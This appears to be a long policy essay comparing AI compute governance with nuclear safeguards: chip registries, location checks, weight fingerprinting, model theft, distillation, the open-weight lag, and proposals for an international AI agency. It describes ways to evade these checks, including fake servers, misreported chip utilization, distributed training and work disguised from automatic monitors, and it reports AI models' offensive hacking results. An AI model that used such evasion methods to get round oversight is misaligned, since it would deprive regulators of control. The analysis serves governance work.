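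Inspectors can estimate a training run's compute from the model size and training text the developer declares, or from the number of chips and days, and the two estimates should agree. But the 40% utilization figure is uncertain, so an exact chip count does not guarantee an exact account of what the chips did. If a developer reports 40% but achieves 50%, the chips would perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations while the declared run accounted for only 10²⁶, leaving 2.5 × 10²⁵ for a secret project.

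### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already set thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these rules prohibits companies from training large models.

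Some draft treaties go further and would ban training above a set amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include such a ban, with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions above, 290 chips could reach the lowest threshold in 100 days, while reaching the highest in the same time would take 290,000. The strictest draft also calls for monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips could reach in 18 days, so it would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

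Proposals also differ on which way a threshold should move. Belfield expects it to rise, so that the rules always apply to only a few of the largest models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says it will have to fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. A rising threshold suits a government that wants to watch the leading companies at a tolerable cost, but it is wrong for one that wants to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, because that ability is no less dangerous once more capable models exist.

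Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want experts to lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. They note that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. Their method needs good tests, and one reason for counting compute was that tests miss things. But a test of general ability can help set a threshold even if it misses a particular danger.

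Compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised models. By the six-times formula, the largest version of the DNA model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of the European threshold. The American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but Trump revoked the order a month before the model came out.

### Registries and inspections

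Belfield proposes that governments begin with a registry. Each advanced chip would have its own identity, and everyone who made, sold or resold it would report the transfer. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start. Next would come a *chain of custody*, a record of who is responsible for each chip at each moment. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to account for it, so every company would have a reason to be careful about its customers. Auditors would check random samples of chips in factories, warehouses and data centres.

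Little of this exists yet. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) review what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, could do within about a year. BIS already inspects some foreign buyers' sites. It also requires data centres that have a special kind of advance approval to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. But its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, and it has no central registry. BIS can tell from its data how many chips a customer has received over the years, but not how many are in the building now.

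Smugglers can also fool inspectors with fake servers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find. Nuclear inspectors also have to watch for dummies, but a convincing dummy of a plutonium container has to emit the right radiation. Chips emit no radiation to measure, and a sticker can get a fake server past a visual check, so an inspector has to switch the machine on and verify each chip's identity using its secret key.

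Chips also leave no trace once they are removed. Uranium particles can reveal an enrichment plant even after its owners have taken out the centrifuges, but inspectors can't swab the walls of a room to learn that a model was trained there last year.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could avoid some of these problems by having owners send chips in for inspection. It would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If smugglers had removed one chip in ten, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056, so removing a few more would be little trouble. But BIS would first need the registry, and embassy staff would have to learn to recognise a chip with a false serial number.

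### Location checks

A remote check would cost less per chip. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the response. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip diverted from Europe to China would respond tens of milliseconds late, a delay much easier to notice than the few microseconds Belfield gives.

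A chip's reply can't travel faster than light, but the system has to allow for ordinary internet connections, which are slower. If it accepts a reply within 20 milliseconds from a chip that should be 500 kilometres away, a smuggler with a fast private line could pass the check from 1,500 kilometres away. Hackers could also take over the trusted server. The method does not work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, when it may be easiest to steal.

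Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also considers such a system feasible if inspectors follow up its leads in person, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

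A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so Foster's word is the only evidence of what its representatives said, though the company's own development work makes his account believable.

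The bill is less strict than it sounds. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and give it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who can predict a visit can prepare for it. Iraq's 1990 plan to extract its inspected uranium between two visits supports this objection.

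### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to do this without handing over a company's secrets. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that its declared runs produced those weights, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. Fingerprints from a secret run would not match any declared run.

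Inspectors could use a small sample, for the same reason as with return requests. If a secret run used a tenth of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each, inspectors who read 30 random chips would probably find at least one with the fingerprint. The design therefore scales well, as long as the company can't switch off the recording and has no chips the inspectors don't know about.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing the recorder outside the chips, on the link that carries all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Two rival countries may never agree on a processor that both trust, so a design that doesn't need one would remove a serious obstacle.

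These are research designs, and no government uses them to enforce a rule on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary physical inspection as ready for use, although it takes many staff and can't be continuous. The survey also cites an AI audit scheme whose highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

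| Step | What it would tell inspectors | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Whether declared chips are present | In use for some US exports |
| Inventory logs | Which chips should be present | A duty for some approved data centres |
| Central chip registry | Who owns each chip | Proposal |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner still has a chip | Proposal |
| Timed location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototypes |
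| Records of weights and network traffic | What the chips computed | Research designs |

Mauricio Baker (2023) compared checking large-scale AI training with verifying three types of nuclear arms-control agreement. He concluded that it could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, but only if governments prepared. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a modest early system that they could expand quickly if political will emerged. Judging by the table, those preparations are still at an early stage.

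### A significant quantity that shrinks

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did decades ago, so the IAEA can keep its significant quantity at 8 kg. Kamel writes that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target", because it depends on improvements in algorithms.

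If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, the run on 29,000 chips would need about 3,200 two years later. The measured rate is probably higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale of ability and compares how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. Its central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, or about ninefold among the models with the most efficient algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older study's range of twofold to sixfold a year, and the estimates Barnett collects range from threefold to 60-fold.

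| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| 3-fold | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 4,800 | 800 |
| 9-fold | 3,200 | 360 |
| 60-fold | 480 | 8 |

All these figures are for H100s working for 100 days. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, since one of Nvidia's B200s does the work of about two and a half H100s. Critics of the IAEA's figure for plutonium want to cut it eightfold, from 8 kg to 1 kg. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it takes 14 months to fall eightfold.

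The yearly rate may exaggerate what someone with few chips can achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from companies using more compute, and a group with 800 chips would benefit less than the table suggests. But the evidence relies partly on extrapolation. The group would also have to learn methods that the leading companies often keep secret.

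Counting chips still helps identify who is likely to reach a new ability first. The International AI Safety Report finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the most advanced models still require enormous clusters. But if a run on 29,000 chips produces a dangerous ability, and the compute needed for it then falls sixfold a year, a group with 1,000 chips could match it in a little under two years. A chip registry can give governments that time to prepare, but it can't make the ability permanently scarce the way fissile material is.

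### Looking for chips from outside

Inspectors also need to know about chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Known smaller firms own some of the other 4.5 million, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Part of this gap exists mainly because owners don't have to report their chips, so a reporting requirement could close that part quickly.

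Large data centres are hard to hide. Above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, they need large cooling plants that look odd on a building of that size. In one test, a computer program analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. If its requirements fell sixfold each year, the training run in the example would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about seven months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impossible before tracking new ones or monitoring declared ones does. They add that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

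In November 2026 Epoch AI showed that outsiders can estimate how much computing equipment is running at a site too big to hide. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, and counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat they could remove. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four others had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above the towers and blurred fan blades indicated that buildings were running. Cottier and Bye found no such signs at one of the four groups, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 megawatts of equipment was in operation.

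To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed whatever it was selling four months earlier. They estimated that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the high end is almost four times the low end. That is too imprecise for nuclear accounting, but precise enough for some purposes. Even 36,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so the site is well above the level set by California and the old American order. The images can't show whether Huawei is using the chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

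This kind of work is also the easiest part of the IAEA's practice to transfer to AI. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and discussed three in detail. She rates a copy of the IAEA's Open Source Information System as the most feasible. That system is a database that gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to sort, and researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, because AI companies already publish safety reports but can choose what to include. She gives a low rating to a compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre, like the inventories of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA.

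Krawec ranks the tools by how easy they would be to introduce, not by how much they would reveal. In the nuclear system, open sources mainly help inspectors decide whether a state's declarations and their own measurements make sense. An AI version would have no declarations or measurements to compare with open sources. She marks down the hardware list for a political reason, which is that no international body has the power to demand one. The list is practical, since BIS already collects inventory logs from some data centres.

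### What a chip count misses

Separated plutonium has almost no innocent use outside a few well-known facilities, whereas companies use AI chips every day to run chatbots, write software and recommend films. Owning 29,000 chips is legal, so inspectors who find them have to work out whether they are training a forbidden model. The pattern of traffic between the chips can help somewhat. During training, chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange updates to the weights, while small groups of chips can work separately when a finished model serves customers. But in reward-based training the model spends much of its time attempting problems, which looks very much like serving customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that users could disguise their work to trick an automatic monitor.

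Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries that don't trust any of the monitors could switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. This would be about as easy to verify as anything in arms control. But it would also shut down every useful service that runs on those chips, so governments would agree to it only in an emergency.

A developer could also divide the training among smaller sites. Twenty-nine sites with 1,000 chips each would have as much compute as the cluster in the example, and satellites would probably detect none of them. Sharing updates between distant sites is slow, because a full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Researchers have found ways for each site to train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which makes slow connections much less of a problem. Barnett's possible answers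 include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would extend inspection to more universities and ordinary businesses.

Developers also add abilities after the main training run. The strictest draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training, which 29 chips could reach in 100 days. If Beren Millidge is right that Mythos Preview got its hacking skill from deliberate practice on security exercises, inspectors would have learned little about the danger from its total compute, because the exercises, which are only data, mattered more.

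Finally, a model can do more if its users let it work for longer. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser took more than a day of running time, none of which counts as training compute. Barnett notes that such long runs may still need large clusters, which inspectors could watch. But a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a handful, so after training ends, inspectors would also have to keep track of the file that contains the model.

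## What changes when the dangerous object can be copied

The IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium, so if a thief takes 8 kg from a plant, inspectors with good enough instruments can notice that it is missing. The same kind of accounting would not detect a thief copying an AI model's weights, because the developer would still have all of them.

A model can also run for years without using up its weights, and its thousandth copy works as well as the original. A bomb uses up its plutonium, so a state that wants ten bombs has to make enough plutonium for ten.

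Copying is also very hard to undo. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and IAEA inspectors compared the enriched uranium it declared with the production records of its enrichment plant. But a developer that deleted a model could not show inspectors that nobody had kept a copy.

### Theft

A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Developers can slow such a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. This limit is practical because customers mostly receive text, which takes up little space. At one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, giving the security team that long to notice it.

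In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Levels 4 and 5 cover attacks by states, and he thinks companies may need help from their government's intelligence agencies to reach them. Such help could bring more oversight. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute suggests that some AI companies might not want the kind of oversight that defence companies accept.

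Laws against stealing trade secrets do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Employees and partners can also leak a model. "All it takes is one person to leak the model", the defence analyst Paul Scharre says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

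Someone who steals the weights of an unreleased model gains all its capabilities, perhaps before anyone outside the company has tested it, but still needs chips to run it.

### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them for good. It can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve the protections or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, can still do all of this. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so it could not impose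 such a rule on people who already have them.

The United States allows developers to publish model weights. The government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It has also not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. A voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' hacking ability reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Finding the users would also be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that companies across the American economy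 already use Chinese open models and that much of this use is hard to track.

The remaining physical barrier is the hardware needed to run the model. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the newsletter Interconnects. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips. If users compressed them to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, 18 chips would be enough. Few people own 18 H100s, but anyone with a modest budget can rent them by the hour.

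### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also reproduce an ability without seeing the weights. In *distillation*, the developer sends many questions to an existing model, records the answers and trains its own model to predict them. The new model's weights differ from the old one's, so inspectors could not recognise it as a copy by comparing files. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

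The US government believes that Chinese companies do this to American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024 in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these firms' development strategy and makes building a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

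The agencies can see evidence that outsiders can't, but their account is careless with dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's training. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer, but a few weeks of another model's answers can bring a company close to the frontier only if it already has a strong model of its own.

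A distilled model also learns only from the answers the original model gives. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses most offensive hacking work, so its answers contain few examples of attacks. But they contain plenty of good programming, and if Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general progress in coding, a model that learns to program from Astra may also learn some hacking.

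The barriers to distillation are partly contractual and partly technical. American companies can look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and change the answers they give to suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would add legal penalties. Hansen (2026) supports the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* as a way to gain time for safety work. A developer can prevent distillation completely by keeping a model internal, but others could still steal the model or rediscover it independently.

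### Independent rediscovery

Other developers can reach the same ability through their own research. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured. They came from rival companies within weeks of each other, so if either company had withheld its model, the ability would still have existed elsewhere.

Leaders of a race tend to overestimate how long rivals will need to catch up. President Truman and many of his aides ignored their scientific advisers and convinced themselves that the Soviet Union would need decades to build an atomic bomb, CyberScoop recounts, but it needed four years.

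No law stops a company from rediscovering an ability, so the barriers are money, skilled people and chips. Chips still matter a good deal. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It would expect to need 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the chip rules and the new defences against distillation, so it is hard to tell how much each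 contributes.

### How far open models lag

The time between the release of a closed model and an open one of equal ability is a rough measure of how well these barriers work together. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

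K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap has since grown by a day each day to reach 93 days, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Somebody waiting to download an ability therefore waited about two months. Raschka counts from the day a closed model becomes public, but developers use their models internally before that, so the ability existed before Raschka's count begins.

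The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests in October. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Mythos Preview (165) and the best closed models of October (171). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

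| Measurement | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, January to September 2025 | Hacking | Several | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | General | Several | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July. But when the British and American governments tested its hacking ability that month, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The governments published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber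 Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on new simulated company networks with stronger defences than the older ones. K3.1 Pro took over the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These differences are far too small to show which model is better, but the results are good evidence that the two are close. Neither took over the hardest network, though two of OpenAI's Astra models had. Nobody was defending any of the networks, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would do against a well-guarded company.

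### What a few months are worth

When downloadable models lag restricted ones by only a few months, rules about any particular model soon lose their effect. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November people in almost any country could download K3.1 Pro, which hacked about as well in AISI's tests, so even perfect compliance would have delayed foreign access to that level of hacking ability by only about five months. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tests, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

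International institutions work far more slowly than that. The IAEA draws its conclusions about each state once a year, and six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin cites, thinks open models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, so a treaty about those models would almost certainly come too late.

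A permanent system could still be useful, because the delay begins again with each new ability. If closed developers had to report a dangerous ability as soon as they found it, and open models always matched it five months later, defenders would get five months' warning every time. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think export controls can give a country some time but can't stop a technology from spreading.

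Defenders can do a lot to protect software. Project Glasswing let selected companies start repairing flaws with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's researchers had predicted that comparable open models would arrive within six to twelve months, and GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro suggest that they arrived near the early end of that range. But repairs only help once users install them, and a published repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

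The strain became visible in October, when so many serious flaws were disclosed that people called the month "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He notes that emergency responders were overstretched, but thinks this may be a sign that the system is working. He has a point, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. Counts of successful attacks would be better evidence than counts of flaws.

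A lag of this length helps defenders much less in biology. The first COVID-19 vaccine developers took a record eleven months or so to get from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. If an open model could help someone design a new pathogen five months after a closed one could, defenders would not have finished preparing even if they had known exactly what to prepare for.

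### The case against treating AI like uranium

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong model for AI, partly because AI is easy to copy. They describe non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition. Horowitz and Kahn think chips meet it poorly, because people smuggle them, China can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

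They also stress that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in every industry, so a rule that keeps it from dangerous people can easily keep it from everyone else. They accept that AI may help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that having more people with physics doctorates also helps, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

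Their most original argument is that AI's strategic value is continuous: a better model is more useful than a worse one, but there is no threshold like the one a state crosses when it gets its first nuclear weapon. Even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They allow that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

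AI's value to a whole country grows gradually as models improve. Particular dangers fit this pattern less well, because an attack that stops one step short of taking over a network has failed, and a slightly better model may complete it. Governments could therefore set a useful threshold for a specific ability. Gradual improvement also makes a single leak less disastrous than critics of the nuclear comparison tend to suggest. A bomb stolen in 1950 could have destroyed a city decades later if its owners maintained it, but a model stolen in 2024 would achieve little against software that newer models have since helped to repair.

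Chatham House argued in 2023 that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it can be copied. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose secret work by finding even tiny amounts. AI is "essentially software-based", which makes it difficult or impossible to contain, especially once developers publish models. Chatham House preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before companies sell them.

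Belfield replies that this is true of a trained model but not of training. He wrote in 2024 that, if the trend continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent. Inspectors could monitor training on that scale, as they monitor enrichment, before there is a file to copy. He adds that running models on a large scale also requires advanced chips, so a country that stole a frontier model's weights but had few chips could serve few users and run few agents. He therefore considers the difference from nuclear technology one of degree.

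How much that difference matters depends on who has the copy. Belfield's reply is strong against states, because a government that wants millions of agents working for months needs a large data centre, which other countries can see and whose supply of chips they may be able to limit. The reply is weak against a criminal who wants to break into a hundred small companies, which doesn't take a large data centre. At AISI's price of $42 per success, the computing would cost about $4,200.

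Bomb designs are also information, and they have spread. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands. His network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave Libya drawings of a bomb. When Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, it still had no working enrichment plant. Non-proliferation has survived such leaks because a design is only a small part of what a bomb-maker needs. Chatham House is therefore right about AI where an attacker needs little besides the file, as in hacking, but much less clearly right where the attacker also needs a laboratory or many chips.

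### Whether to restrict open weights

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models can make people less safe. If users can't get an open model legally, some will turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies or foreign providers, and regulators will see less of what they do. Poorer countries would suffer most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs, so a downloaded model is the only kind many governments can control themselves.

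Gomes adds that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers removed much of the safety training from both an open model and a closed one that OpenAI let customers adapt, each at trivial cost. Gomes would rather build protections into chips, so that others could verify what a chip was running, and have an international body check the chips.

Open models also help defenders directly. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. AISI says organisations can run open models privately, without sending data to the developer, and that its own researchers need model weights for some safety work. Open models can also be far cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus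 4.5 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. The low price helps the gang as much as the hospital. Weaknesses in closed models are also easier to correct, because OpenAI can stop a customer from adapting its model, but nobody can take back a published file.

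Gomes's evidence for displacement is also too weak to support his argument. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but not that restricting a dangerous model leads to more harm than publishing it. His proposed chip protections would also do nothing about the millions of chips already in use.

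The case for openness is strongest for models whose abilities are already common, because holding those back protects nobody. It is weakest for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because releasing it ends the defenders' head start. A sensible rule would delay that release until defenders had used their head start, rather than ban open models altogether. The United States could not make such a rule work alone, because the strongest open models are Chinese. An American rule would hold back Ergo and leave K3.1 Pro available to everyone.

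## Proposals for an international AI agency and the politics they depend on

American rules can't restrict Chinese models, so people who want to control dangerous AI abilities tend to propose an international body, usually modelled on the IAEA. They disagree about what it should do, and its powers would depend on bargains between governments, as the IAEA's did.

### Versions of an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted an authority that could inspect any project above a set level of ability or compute, require audits, test whether its systems met safety standards, and restrict their release. The authority would deal only with threats to humanity's survival and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

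António Guterres said the following month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only the UN's member states could create one. An advisory body he appointed reported in September 2024 that it was not recommending an agency yet. It proposed regular talks between governments and a scientific panel to assess evidence. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, but the panel has no power to carry out inspections.

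Belfield would start with national law. Governments would first require companies to give notice of large training runs, then to submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually to get permission in advance, as for a rocket launch. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and monitor whether they work. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join, because they could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between allies. He also explores a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. For that project, he leaves agreements with adversaries until last.

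The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, "Plan A", in which two rivals, the United States and China, agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make all AI research public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The two powers also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. The scenario is more a recommendation than a forecast. The project wrote it as a story because it thinks most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe a plausible world in which they succeed. Even in this story, the deal comes only just in time. Open research would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also give useful methods to anyone outside the deal who had chips.

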